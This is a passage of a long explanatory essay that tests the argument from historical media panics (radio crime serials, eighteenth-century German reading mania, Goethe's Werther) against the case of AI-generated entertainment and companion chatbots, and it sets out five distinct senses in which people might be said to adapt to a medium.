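# Do past moral panics over absorbing media predict how people will adapt to generative entertainment?

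## The argument from past media panics, and the terms it uses

Generative entertainment is any story, video, music, game or conversation that an AI model produces and that people use for amusement or company. Some people fear that some users, especially children, will be unable to stop using it or will be harmed by it. People had similar fears about novels, radio serials, television, video games and the internet, and much of that fear later faded. Some writers infer that people will adapt to generative entertainment too. Others reply that there is no real precedent for a machine that makes entertainment for one person and changes it while that person watches or talks.

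Radio is a good first case because the fear of it was strong and has since disappeared. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". According to the psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Preston found that the children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. Preston's typical "radio addict" listened from about four in the afternoon until bedtime, which was around ten for spoiled children and nine for less indulged ones. Jason Feifer quotes that description in his book *Build for Tomorrow* (2022), which was excerpted on Future, a site run by the venture capital firm Andreessen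 Horowitz.

Many others shared the worry. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Time reported that a man in Britain had written to the Times of London that the BBC's nightly thriller about the agent Dick Barton was making children "a new kind of drug addict". In a speech that Time also covered, the chairman of the US broadcasting regulator, Wayne Coy, described a poll of more than 300 pediatricians, psychologists and other experts, 90 percent of whom thought crime programs had a bad psychological effect on children.

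That was opinion, with little measurement behind it. *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941), a survey of the field from the same year as Preston's study, warned that much more research was needed to prove that delinquent children would have stayed out of trouble without gangster serials. It cited one comparison in which delinquent and non-delinquent boys from similar neighborhoods liked about the same programs. For *Chills and thrills* (1998), P. M. Dennis went through the periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that the thriller controversy was among radio's most publicized issues, but that psychologists took little interest in such questions until television came. Preston's figures show that heavy listening and bad nerves went together, but this could be because nervous children sought out thrillers.

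Then the worry went away. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play if it kept them off their phones.

### Three degrees of generative entertainment

"AI entertainment" covers things that differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a radio serial, and it helps to separate three degrees.

At the lowest level, an AI model makes a single work for everyone. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) mentions an AI-generated country song that topped a US Billboard chart, and the clips that people made and shared on OpenAI's video app Sora. People hear such a song as they would any other recording, since it is the same for every listener and does not change.

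At the next level, the model makes something for one user. Google's NotebookLM, for example, can turn a user's documents into a podcast that no one else ever needs to hear. This is personalization in a stronger sense than on Netflix or TikTok, where software picks for each viewer from things that people made for many viewers.

At the highest degree, the content changes as the user responds. On Character.AI, people talk with chatbots that play Socrates, Draco Malfoy or a "Guy Best Friend", and each reply depends on what the user just wrote. Content can be responsive without being personalized. Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams on the video site Twitch, responds to a crowd. Viewers pay to influence what it does next, and all of them see the result. A companion chatbot is both responsive and personalized, since it answers one person and can draw on what that person has told it.

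The radio dramas Preston studied were the same for every child and did not change with the child's reaction. The comparison with radio is therefore easy to make for the AI country song but much harder for the chatbot, so an argument that works for the song may fail for the chatbot.

### Moral panic, media panic and the cycle of technology panics

Episodes like the radio scare are usually called "moral panics". The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in 1972, in a study of the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose seaside disturbances had alarmed the country. In Cohen's definition, which Garland (2008) quotes at length in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition, episode or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way, editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it,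 and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The condition then "disappears, submerges or deteriorates and becomes more visible".

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into five criteria:

- concern: some conduct or event causes heightened anxiety;
- hostility: people come to see those responsible as "folk devils", Cohen's word for the villains of a panic;
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and fairly unified;
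- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the danger it poses;
- volatility: the alarm rises suddenly and can vanish as fast.

Garland thinks the list leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen: the moral soul-searching that goes with a panic, and the habit of treating the problem as a symptom, so that a fight on a beach becomes evidence of what has gone wrong with the country.

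The radio scare meets some of these tests better than others. Many people were concerned, and Coy's poll suggests near consensus among experts. Hostility is harder to identify, because the children were the supposed victims and nobody treated them as villains. In 1992, the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner introduced a narrower term, "media panic", for cases like this. It refers to the alarm that can build as a new medium spreads and public debate focuses on how children use it. Orben's similar term, "technology panic", refers to a period when the general population worries intensely about a particular technology.

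Orben offers an account of why such panics keep coming back. She describes a four-stage cycle, which she names after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push the same boulder uphill forever.

The cycle begins with the creation of the panic, when a new medium starts to fill children's free time and adults connect it with whatever change in the young already troubles them. Orben thinks this is largely due to technological determinism, the belief that technologies are the main force shaping a society and that society has little power to shape them. In one study she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. The belief is also hard to change with evidence, because its holders can always say that the true effects will take more years to appear.

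In the next stage, which Orben calls political outsourcing, politicians take up the cause of protecting children from a new industry and hand the search for an answer to scientists, who gain funding and prestige from it. The cause gets politicians headlines, and they can avoid more awkward subjects such as inequality. Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself in 1954 by investigating comics. In the same year the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book that blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and legal restrictions on comics followed. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and critics later blamed it on video games, song lyrics and YouTube.

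The scientists then carry over little from research on the last technology, because they have no shared theory of what media do to people. At first they treat the medium and its audience as uniform, and look for a link with the outcome people fear: anxiety for radio, maladjustment for comics, aggression for video games, depression for social media. Later they examine which children are affected, which content affects them, and whether the medium causes the outcome or the reverse. This is progress, but researchers return to the cruder approach when the next technology arrives.

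In the last stage, the evidence comes too late to be useful. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, so much else depends on it that controlling it is expensive and slow. Meanwhile, a newer technology appears and public attention shifts to it. Orben thinks most panics end this way. Evidence did not reassure the public in any of the cases she reviews.

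The cycle is an interpretation of a handful of episodes, all of which produced a panic. Orben does not count technologies that arrived quietly, or old fears that proved right and so no longer seem like panics. But the cycle is a persuasive explanation of how alarm over radio could die down without anyone learning whether radio was harmful.

### The adaptation argument

The inference from this history to AI has four premises:

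1. Earlier absorbing media caused fear that they would capture or damage the people who used them.
2. People adapted to each of those media.
3. Whatever made them adapt will work again.
4. Generative entertainment resembles those media in the respects that matter.

Therefore people will probably adapt to generative entertainment.

Hardly anyone disputes that the fears existed. But the claim that people adapted could mean that alarm faded, use levelled off, no lasting harm appeared, people learned to control their use, or institutions adjusted. The account of radio so far clearly shows only that alarm faded.

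Writers who use the argument tend to pass over the premise about causes. An early exception is the educator Josette Frank, who worked for the same Child Study Association that Gruenberg directed. In her 1949 pamphlet *Comics, Radio, Movies—and Children*, Frank reminded parents that earlier generations had thought books bred idleness and had kept *Huckleberry Finn* from the young. She predicted that "sooner or later" people would probably accept comics, radio and films too, and learn to use them as they had learned to use books. Frank had a stake in the matter, having worked on the Superman radio serial, but her forecast was a good one. She also gave a cause for the change, learning, which she did not expect to happen unaided. She asked parents to watch for children who were too absorbed in horror, and wanted an end to the sale of sordid picture magazines to children.

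Orben's cycle suggests that worry about a medium fades instead because a newer one comes along. If people got used to radio by learning to manage it, they may learn to manage chatbots too, given time and some help. But if they stopped worrying about radio only because they had television to worry about, we can expect alarm over chatbots to end one day while learning very little from the history about how users will fare.

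Orben's paper supports both sides on whether new media resemble old media. She writes that each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than first appears, which supports the adaptation argument. But in discussing how governments might evaluate technologies, she also says that the past is often too different from the future to be used to predict a new technology's effects. The two statements are compatible, since media can be alike in most ways and differ in the one that determines the outcome. Still, anyone who quotes the first statement to support the adaptation argument has to address the second.

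The argument is common, and a version based on personal experience goes back at least to 1939. That year *Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, an item in the *New Zealand Listener*, reported the views of a Dr. Martin, director of the Australian Institute of Psychology. Martin had read Deadwood Dick stories avidly as a boy and did not believe that thrillers harmed the average healthy youngster. Steven Pinker made a broader version of the argument in a 2010 *New York Times* essay, saying that new media have always set off moral panics and that crime was falling while critics accused comic books, and later video games, of causing it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has written at length against "technopanics", arguing that education and gradual coping usually serve people better than preventive regulation. NetFamilyNews, a site about young people online, also uses the word and lists the harms of such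 panics, including bad laws and fewer chances for young people to take part in digital culture.

*A Brief History of Moral Panics About Kids and Media* (2025) traces the pattern to a wish to protect children and the natural wariness of adults who grew up without the new medium. Feifer goes furthest, asking readers what they once feared and now love, and advising them to say yes to the next new thing. He uses Orben's cycle as his framework, but her own conclusion is more cautious. She expects a harmful technology to appear eventually, and she wants earlier evidence and policies that governments can correct as they go, so that society can spot it quickly.

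Those who reject the argument disagree about where it fails. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Meta Plans To Crank the Dopamine Machine With Infinite AI-Generated Content* presents it as the objection of a doubtful reader, who points out that television came and went and "we're mostly fine". The newsletter replies that television was only a prototype. Television could not even let viewers choose what it showed, whereas an AI system might one day generate on the spot whatever would best hold a particular person's attention. This reply disputes the resemblance between old and new media, but it is a forecast, and the newsletter concedes that no such system exists yet. The writer also admits that he feels grateful when a video game has him hooked, and that his unease about Meta's plans might be ordinary resistance to something new.

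Neil Postman, whose *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) the newsletter alludes to, would have disputed an earlier step in the argument, the claim that people adapted to television at all. He took from Aldous Huxley the fear that nobody would need to ban books because nobody would want to read one. On that view, people may stop worrying about entertainment because it has captivated them. The adaptation argument counts fading alarm in its favor, but alarm would fade in either case. Postman's position has a similar weakness, because if calm is a sign of captivation and alarm is a sign of danger, no public mood could count against it. Both sides therefore need evidence other than how worried people are.

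Kommers and Holtzman say that AI will certainly serve as entertainment, that researchers have no good way to judge whether it benefits people, and that little time remains to shape the outcome. They are less interested in forecasting, and would rather prepare for the effects than study them afterwards. If they are right, the adaptation argument is risky even where it is plausible, because it encourages people to wait.

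### What the word "panic" leaves open

The adaptation argument gets much of its appeal from the word "panic", which makes a list of past panics sound like a list of false alarms. Calling a reaction a panic means that the fear exceeded the evidence, which can happen even when the thing feared is harmful. Garland writes that the problem behind a moral panic may turn out to be serious, trivial or imaginary. The British scare of the early 1990s over satanic child abuse seems to have had no basis, but ordinary child abuse, which is real, has also been the subject of panics. Cohen's definition also allows for a condition that gets worse after the panic ends.

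Garland's most telling example is Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to write a book debunking the alarm about child pornography on the internet, but he found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern. His general skepticism about panics had been reasonable, but it led him to misjudge this case at first.

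Showing that a past reaction was disproportionate is also difficult. Critics of the moral panic concept have long complained that sociologists who call a reaction excessive are only comparing it with their own opinion of the danger. Goode replies that disproportion is the gap between the harm something does and the concern it arouses, and that researchers can measure it. Garland mostly agrees about questions of fact, such as the size of a risk, but thinks people will go on disagreeing about questions of moral judgment. But measuring disproportion requires an estimate of the harm, and hardly any existed for radio in 1941. By the time psychologists studied media effects in earnest, they were studying television. Someone who calls the radio scare disproportionate may well be right, but is relying more on hindsight than on research.

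A defender of the argument can accept all this and stop using the word. Preston claimed that more than half of the children she saw had something like alcoholism. If that had been true, and those children had been typical, the effects should have been visible when their generation grew up, even without a study. Nobody now attributes the troubles of those adults to *Dick Barton* or its American equivalents. This reply seems fair, and it is enough to refute the most alarming forecasts about radio.

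The argument from past panics is weaker against more modest warnings. A small effect on sleep or nerves could have gone unnoticed, and so could serious harm to a few people. Even Martin, who remembered Deadwood Dick fondly, granted that a thriller might harm the occasional disturbed listener. Television also replaced radio drama as the most absorbing entertainment in the home within about a decade of Preston's study, so some of what looks like adaptation to radio may have been children moving on to television.

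## What it would mean for people to have adapted

A forecast that people will adapt to generative entertainment could be right in one sense of "adapted" and wrong in another. With radio drama, parents stopped worrying without learning whether it had made any child lose sleep. Each of the five senses therefore needs its own definition and evidence.

### Five senses of adaptation

Alarm has faded when fewer people see a medium as a threat than did at the height of the worry. Pollsters can measure this by asking comparable samples the same question over many years. By that measure, Americans have not adapted to social media. *Concerns about social media's negative impact are growing* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that opinion of the apps has worsened over four years and that adults worry more than teenagers. The measure only works for people who were alarmed to begin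 with. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes a Survation survey of 2,087 UK teenagers, 66% of whom were not worried about AI. If they are still not worried in ten years, that will not show that alarm faded.

Use levels off or falls when the hours each user spends stop growing. Measuring this takes several years of time diaries or device logs. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales, put social media use at 4.3 hours a day, with 3.8 hours among 13-year-olds and 4.8 among 17-year-olds. Those figures cover one year, so they cannot show a trend. Hours also don't measure what people watch. In the same survey, the share who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70% to 61% in a year. And when use of one medium falls, people may only have moved to another, so a fair measure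 has to count whatever replaced it. Orben cites estimates that children spent about 10 hours a week on media in 1934 and, fifty years later, nearly 15 hours on television alone.

A medium appears to have done no lasting harm if the people who used it end up as healthy, educated and sociable as similar people who did not. Such non-users are hard to find, because almost everyone soon uses a popular medium. The best evidence often comes from natural experiments, in which a historical accident, such as when a town first received television, takes the place of random assignment. A study that finds no difference is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

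People have learned control when their use matches what they would choose on reflection, without anyone else enforcing it. Researchers can ask people how much they intend to use an app, compare the answers with logs, and follow those who try to cut back. BSI's *Half of young people want to grow up in a world without internet* (2025) reports that 50% of 1,293 Britons surveyed, aged 16 to 21, said a social media curfew would improve their lives. Presumably many of them have not managed to impose one on themselves. But some may want a curfew that also applies to their friends, because logging off alone means missing what everyone else is doing, and better self-control would not solve that.

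Institutions adjust when laws, schools, companies or families change their rules and customs in response to the medium. Neither support for a rule nor the rule itself shows that behavior has changed. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) documents such support. Forrest found that teenagers in Britain doubted anyone would obey a ban. The Youth Endowment Fund found that teenagers support age restrictions, but that those closest to violence say they would get around them. A rule should count as adaptation only if it changes use or harm compared with places that lack it.

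### Four hard cases

Suppose the people in a town watch television for five hours a day and no longer worry about it. Their viewing has stopped rising, although it remains high. We can't tell whether they have learned to control it, because they might be able to stop easily but have no reason to try. Their lack of worry also doesn't show whether they are healthy.

Suppose a woman deletes an app after years of regretting the time she spent on it. She no longer uses it and has learned control, at least over that app. But she is more alarmed about it than when she started, the lost years may count as lasting harm, and no institution helped her.

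In a third case, use falls across a country only because a law limits it, as some laws limit children's gaming. Institutions have adjusted, but people may not have learned to control their own use, and it might rise again if the government repealed the law. Alarm may also still be high, since it probably led to the law.

The last case is a generation that never knew life before the medium. Its members may feel no alarm, but this is because they grew up with it, not because they changed their minds. They may use it more each year, and if all of them use it, researchers can't compare them with unexposed people of the same age.

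These cases show that a person or a society can adapt in one or two of the five senses without adapting in the others.

### Whether contentment shows that nothing was lost

The people in the five-hour town say they are happy. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives an influential reason for doubting such reports, though it may seem presumptuous to tell people that they have lost something. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has shifted to fit what is available. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because it could not have them, yet a theory that counts only satisfied wants implies that it loses nothing by being kept from them. For Elster, the shift must also happen without the fox noticing, so a fox that deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit would not have an adaptive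 preference.

Suppose a town once had dances and card evenings, which ended when too many people stayed home to watch television. A resident who now says she never cared for cards may, like the fox in Elster's example, have stopped wanting what she can no longer have. This doesn't apply to her neighbor, who gave up cards while the evenings were still running because he liked television better. Elster's idea therefore addresses the worry about absorbing media only where a medium's success removes the alternatives.

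The economist Amartya Sen found a grimmer example in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts that widows suffered more malnutrition than widowers, but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program taught them to expect better. Afterwards they complained much more, but were pleased with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

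Both examples show that people can be content while suffering serious harm, but not that contented television viewers are being harmed. A doctor can diagnose malnutrition without asking the patient how she feels, but no comparable test can establish whether losing an evening of cards has harmed someone.

Contentment can also spread because nobody remembers the alternative. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and so underestimated the long-term decline. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way or the other, 55 showed older people holding the higher baseline.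 In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted species than the oldest did. The review counted results regardless of their size or statistical significance, and most of the studies surveyed fishers and farmers, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

Older people's memories may not deserve the same trust when the subject is media. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) told American adults about an unfamiliar technology and varied its reported age. People rated it more favorably when they believed it dated from before they were born. Attitudes toward real technologies also depended strongly on a person's age when the technology was invented. So older people may exaggerate the harm of whatever arrived in their lifetimes, while younger people may fail to notice what it displaced. Fisheries scientists can sometimes settle such a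 disagreement with catch records. The nearest equivalents for media are old time-use diaries and records of what people did before a medium arrived, which are much patchier.

Several philosophers think we are too suspicious of contented people. One reviewer of Elster's book, writing in the London Review of Books, notes that most of us come to like what we can get and lose the taste for what we can't, and asks why we shouldn't. The English of 1850 were not irrational for liking knick-knacks more and poaching less than the English of 1750 did. The reviewer thinks the fox in the fable goes wrong by deluding itself about the grapes, which goes beyond adapting.

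The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and that a theory that treats this as mere coping overrides their judgment about their own lives, which they know best. In *Adaptive preferences*, Serene Khader warns that people who define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy are especially likely to discount the views of the deprived. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns relays Khader's list of mistakes outsiders make, which includes failing to recognize a good life in another class or culture. Critics of popular entertainment seem especially prone to this mistake, since they are often better educated than its audience and have other ways to spend their free time.

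*What are Adaptive Preferences?* offers a partial solution by separating the claim that someone misjudges her own interests from the claim that her contentment should not decide what she is owed. Sen's widows may have been rational to put their children's food first, but they were still entitled to enough to eat. Similarly, a government could decide that every child should have the chance of a full night's sleep, even if tired children don't complain, without implying that children who enjoy their phones are deluded.

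Contentment is still some evidence that people have lost nothing important, but its strength depends on how likely they would be to feel content if they had. In the extreme case, described in the preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, preferences adapt without limit, so people are satisfied whatever happens and their satisfaction cannot guide a choice. For a milder case, suppose that 90% of populations that lose nothing important end up content, and that 80% of those that lose something important do too. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and then learns that people are content, should raise the probability that nothing important was lost from 50% to only about 53% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). Learning that people are discontented would lower it to about 33% (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.2). These figures are invented, but discontent is the more informative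 result whenever most populations end up content either way.

BSI also found that 47% of its young respondents would prefer to be young in a world without the internet. They have hardly known such a world and still say they want it, so their preferences have not fully adapted to what they have. But they can wish for an imaginary world without giving anything up. The women in Andhra Pradesh gave better evidence because they had lived both ways. For media, the closest equivalent is to ask people who have gone without an app for some weeks whether they want it back.

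### The average user and the heavy user

Every measure so far can look good on average while a minority does badly. Suppose a billion people use a companion chatbot and 1% of them, or ten million people, lose control of their use. If they spend ten hours a day on it and everyone else spends one, the average is 1.09 hours, about five minutes more than if nobody had a problem. A survey the size of BSI's would probably include about 13 of these heavy users, which is too few to study.

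The rate can also fall while the number of people in trouble rises. If the rate fell to 0.5% while the number of users grew to three billion, it would be fair to say that people had become better at controlling their use, but fifteen million would now be in trouble.

The relevant number is how many extra cases the medium causes, not the total, because some of these people would otherwise have lost control of something else, such as gambling or drink. A true rate of 1% would also refute a claim as sweeping as Preston's. "Most people will be fine" and "millions will be harmed" may both be true, so the historical record has to be checked against each claim separately.

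### How long adaptation takes

One person can adapt within weeks or years, by getting bored (habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus) or by learning to leave the phone in another room. A population can adapt over decades without anyone changing, as people who remember life before the medium die and younger people who never knew it take their place. To tell the two apart, pollsters would have to follow people born in the same years as they age. If these people worry as much at 70 as they did at 30 while the national average falls, generational replacement explains the decline.

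Rules and customs develop at no fixed pace. A legislature can pass an age limit in a year, but a custom such as keeping phones off the dinner table may take much longer to spread. Institutions can also make matters worse by adjusting in ways that leave them dependent on the medium, as Collingridge warned. A school that sets homework on a video platform has adjusted to the platform, but has also made the platform harder to restrict.

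Television replaced radio drama too soon to test the slower kinds of adaptation, since few of the children Preston saw can have raised their own children on radio serials. Evidence about how individuals adapt to generative entertainment could come within a few years, but evidence about a generation that grew up with it won't come until the 2040s at the earliest. Even if that generation does well, the first people to use the technology may not have.

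The scorecard below sets out the evidence that would count for and against each sense, with radio drama as the first entry.

| Sense | Evidence for | Evidence against | Radio drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm fades | The same poll question finds less worry over the years | Worry stays level or grows | Yes |
| Use levels off or falls | Hours per user stop growing, and no similar medium takes up the difference | Hours keep growing, or users move to something more absorbing | Fell, but television replaced it |
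| No lasting harm appears | Years later, users do as well as similar non-users, and so do the heaviest users | A gap opens and persists, overall or among heavy users | No sign of mass harm; small or rare harm untested |
| People learn control | Use comes close to what people intend, without outside limits | Many try to cut back and fail | Unknown |
| Institutions adjust | Rules or customs reduce harm, compared with places that lack them | People ignore the rules, or institutions come to depend on the medium | Unknown |

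## Reading mania in the eighteenth century

Novels allow a longer test of adaptation than radio drama, because about a century passed between the height of the alarm over novels and the arrival of film. The alarm was loudest in the German states, where critics in the last third of the eighteenth century complained of *Lesesucht* (reading addiction) and *Lesewut* (reading rage). *Leselust, Goût de la Lecture, Love of Reading* (Mäkinen, 2013) reports that a Google Books search found *Lesesucht* first in a book of 1755, then 25 times in the 1780s and more than 50 times in the 1790s. Some of that increase reflects the growing number of books.

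### What the critics feared

Critics worried most about new readers: women, the young, servants and the lower classes generally. In 1773 Rudolph Heinrich Zobel wrote against the addiction to reading among women of low rank. Hoffmann, in *Höchst-wichtige Erinnerungen zur rechten Zeit* (1795), complained that the many new books went to people who had no time or no calling to read much, such as immature students. According to Mäkinen, contemporaries generally believed that daily reading required a self-control that uneducated people lacked.

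Critics blamed novels for a wide range of harms. The folklorist Hermann Bausinger, in *Aufklärung und Lesewut* (1979), thinks the main complaint at first was that sentimental novels made people soft and useless. In 1776 the writer Justus Möser mocked a well-born girl who whimpered whenever someone wrung a pigeon's neck, but was too tender-hearted to help a sick person. Other critics thought that fiction made people dissatisfied with their own lives, and then with the government, or that it filled the memory with undigested ideas. Batts, in *The Reading Mania in Eighteenth-Century Germany* (2003), adds that critics also blamed novels for causing idleness, weakening parents' authority and letting the sexes and classes mix too freely. Johann Gottfried Hoche, in *Vertraute Briefe über die jetzige abentheuerliche Lesesucht* (1794), linked the reading craze to a decline in domestic and public happiness.

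People also worried about the cost of books. This worry was easier to check than the others, and Bausinger thinks it had some basis. An edition of the poet Klopstock cost about half of what most townspeople earned in a year, so a young person could get into financial trouble by buying books.

Medical writing gave the complaints some authority. In 1768 the Swiss physician Samuel-Auguste Tissot published *An Essay on Diseases Incidental to Literary and Sedentary Persons*, which compared people who could not get enough books to people who could not get enough wine. As The Public Domain Review's *Blights of the Bookish* explains, Tissot believed that constant thinking used up a "nervous fluid", so that study weakened the body much as a bleeding wound would. He described a young man whose face went into convulsions after a few pages, and another who concentrated so hard that all his hair fell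 out. Tissot was mainly worried about scholars, and he thought brilliant books were the most dangerous because the pleasure of reading them exhausted the reader, while dull ones only tired the eyes.

*Two Kinds of "Literary Poison"* (2016) helps to explain how doctors' concern spread from scholars to novel readers. For centuries they had described "diseases of the learned" using the ancient medicine of Galen, which traced illness to everyday influences such as air, food, sleep and exercise. On that view, a scholar fell ill because he sat indoors all day and slept badly. A newer school of medicine, to which Tissot also belonged, focused on stimulation of the nerves. It implied that a novel could make readers ill by stirring their emotions, and that leisured people with delicate nerves were most at risk. The two ideas came together in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The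 theory was respectable for its time, but Tissot supported it with a collection of striking cases, which can't show how often reading made people ill.

### How much reading had grown

The critics were reacting to a real change in the book trade. Batts reports that the catalogs of the German book fairs list 978 titles for 1700 and 4,012 for 1800. Over the century, theology fell from 44% of the titles to 6%, while literature rose from 3% to 27%. Much of the growth came late in the century. The University of Alberta's *Wittmann, summary* gives the historian Reinhard Wittmann's figures for the Leipzig fair, which rose from 1,384 titles in 1775 to 3,906 in 1800. Novels made up 11.7% of the 1800 list, or about 450 titles, up from 2.6% in 1740. Bausinger gives much higher totals, about 3,000 German works around 1770 and over 12,000 around 1800, and warns that historians have questioned the fair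 catalogs. But in both sets of figures, output roughly tripled or quadrupled within about thirty years.

Books also became much more expensive, according to Wittmann, so many readers borrowed them. The Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Lending libraries* describes commercial libraries in almost every German city. Other readers pooled their money to buy books. A report reproduced in German History Intersections' *About a Reading Society in Lüneburg* describes a society of 90 to 100 people that acquired 300 to 400 new books a year. Batts mentions that the town of Wunstorf had two reading societies, although only 60 of its 1,600 inhabitants could read. In 1780 a journal complained that even musketeers were having library books fetched to the guardhouse.

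Most Germans, however, took no part in this. Batts puts literacy around 1800 at no more than 15% to 20%, and 90% of the population lived on the land. The historian Rudolf Schenda calculated that even in 1828 German printers produced at most 10 million volumes a year for 30 to 40 million people, or about one volume for every three or four inhabitants. He concluded that the complaints about a general addiction to reading were an "ideological falsification". Bausinger objects that the increase over earlier decades matters more than the absolute number, and that this increase was astonishing. That seems right about the book trade, but it doesn't support the claim that reading mania had spread to all classes.

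Another historian, Rolf Engelsing, argued that people also began to read differently. Families had once read a few books, above all the Bible, over and over, which Engelsing called intensive reading. In the late eighteenth century they switched to extensive reading, reading many books and periodicals once each. He called this change a "reading revolution". Some people noticed the shift at the time. Johann Martin Kutter of Ravensburg complained that people used to keep old prayer books in every house, but now finished a book and threw it "cold into a corner".

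Later historians have been more cautious. Wittmann still thinks a reading revolution took place, but the University of Alberta's *Wittmann* quotes him as denying that the new way of reading replaced the old quickly or completely. He also describes the passionate reading of novelists such as Richardson, Rousseau and Goethe as intensive, so the readers who alarmed people most don't fit Engelsing's scheme well. Bausinger suspects that much of the old intensive reading was dull ritual, and that much of the new kind came from curiosity about the world. Stock lists from 1797 and 1801 show that a printer in Schwäbisch Hall carried mostly theology, but also many books on subjects such as geography, mathematics and winegrowing. According to de Kruif, the number of readers in the Netherlands probably grew only moderately during the century.

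### Werther and the imitation suicides

The most serious charge against any one novel concerned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero loves a woman promised to another man and takes his own life. The book became a bestseller across Europe, and admirers dressed in Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Critics soon claimed that readers were copying his suicide too. Thorson (1998) recounts in *Självmordsepidemi efter ”den unge Werther”?* that Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book, and that a priest in Milan bought every available copy to protect his parishioners.

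The story had some basis in actual deaths. In 1777 newspapers reported the suicide of a 17-year-old in Kiel who had the novel on his table and had asked for a burial like Werther's. In January 1778 Christel von Lassberg died in the river Ilm at Weimar, where Goethe was living, with a copy in her bag. Thorson found a few more reports but concluded that the feared suicide epidemic had not happened.

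*The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther* (2023) describes a more systematic search of digitized newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The search found eight further suicides that the press had linked to the novel, only one of them from before 1835. The newspapers wrote much more about the supposed epidemic than about particular deaths.

Even the documented cases are hard to interpret. A copy of a bestseller found beside someone who has died shows that the person owned it, and perhaps identified with the hero, but someone already in despair might well seek out such a book. The shortage of documented cases also doesn't prove that such deaths were rare, because nobody kept reliable suicide statistics. One newspaper wrote in 1777 that it knew of other deaths but would not report them, to spare the families.

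Later research makes some imitation plausible. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* is a literature review in which 69 studies, the great majority of those covered, found a link between media coverage of suicide and suicidal behavior. The evidence is stronger for news reports than for fiction. So the novel may have contributed to the deaths of a few vulnerable readers, though the great majority came to no such harm.

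### Panic, new medium or class quarrel

Several writers treat the episode as a moral panic. *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England* (Vogorinčić, 2008) finds all the key elements of a moral panic in the English reaction to novels and compares it with later worries about television. *Moral Panic and Reading* (Furedi, 2016) argues that people feared the printed word would weaken moral authority, whatever book or issue prompted their alarm. History Today's *The Media’s First Moral Panic* traces today's "manufactured outrage" back to *Werther*.

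Wrage, in *Jene Fabrik der Bücher*, puts more weight on the change in the medium. He sees the late eighteenth century as a turning point in media history, and the quarrel over reading addiction as the first important modern debate about media harming the young. People reused its arguments against later media. Wrage also thinks that all these debates, up to the early twenty-first century, rely on a "bullet theory", in which a message acts directly on its audience. His account is compatible with the idea of a moral panic, since people can overreact to something that really is new.

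A third group of historians sees the alarm over reading as a quarrel about rank and about what women were allowed to know. Schenda called *Lesesucht* a propaganda word, used by the state and obedient teachers because they feared revolution. Bausinger thinks snobbery also played a part, since reading had become almost a mark of the upper middle class, whose members may have wanted to keep it from the people below them. Scholars, for their part, had given up Latin to reach a wider public and resented that this public preferred lighter books. Josephson (2024), in *Lärdom och läsande kring sekelskiftet 1800*, shows how readily they blamed women for this. In 1787 Johann Georg Schlosser complained that a fashionable audience of courtiers and ladies was spoiling the "free, open and manly" search for truth.

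Progressives attacked the reading craze in much the same terms as conservatives, so Schenda's version is too simple. Some of them wanted ordinary people to think for themselves, and believed that racing through novels would prevent it. But the evidence about class and women still matters, because some of the critics' predictions were probably right. In 1774 the scholar David Christoph Seybold summed up the case against educating the people: women should learn to spin and cook as their grandmothers had, and a peasant who knew more would obey less and might question whether he had to pay so many taxes. Women and peasants did later become more independent, and reading presumably helped. We don't count this as damage, because we no longer share the critics' values. Part of the alarm may therefore have faded because people came to approve of what the critics had feared.

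### Why the alarm faded

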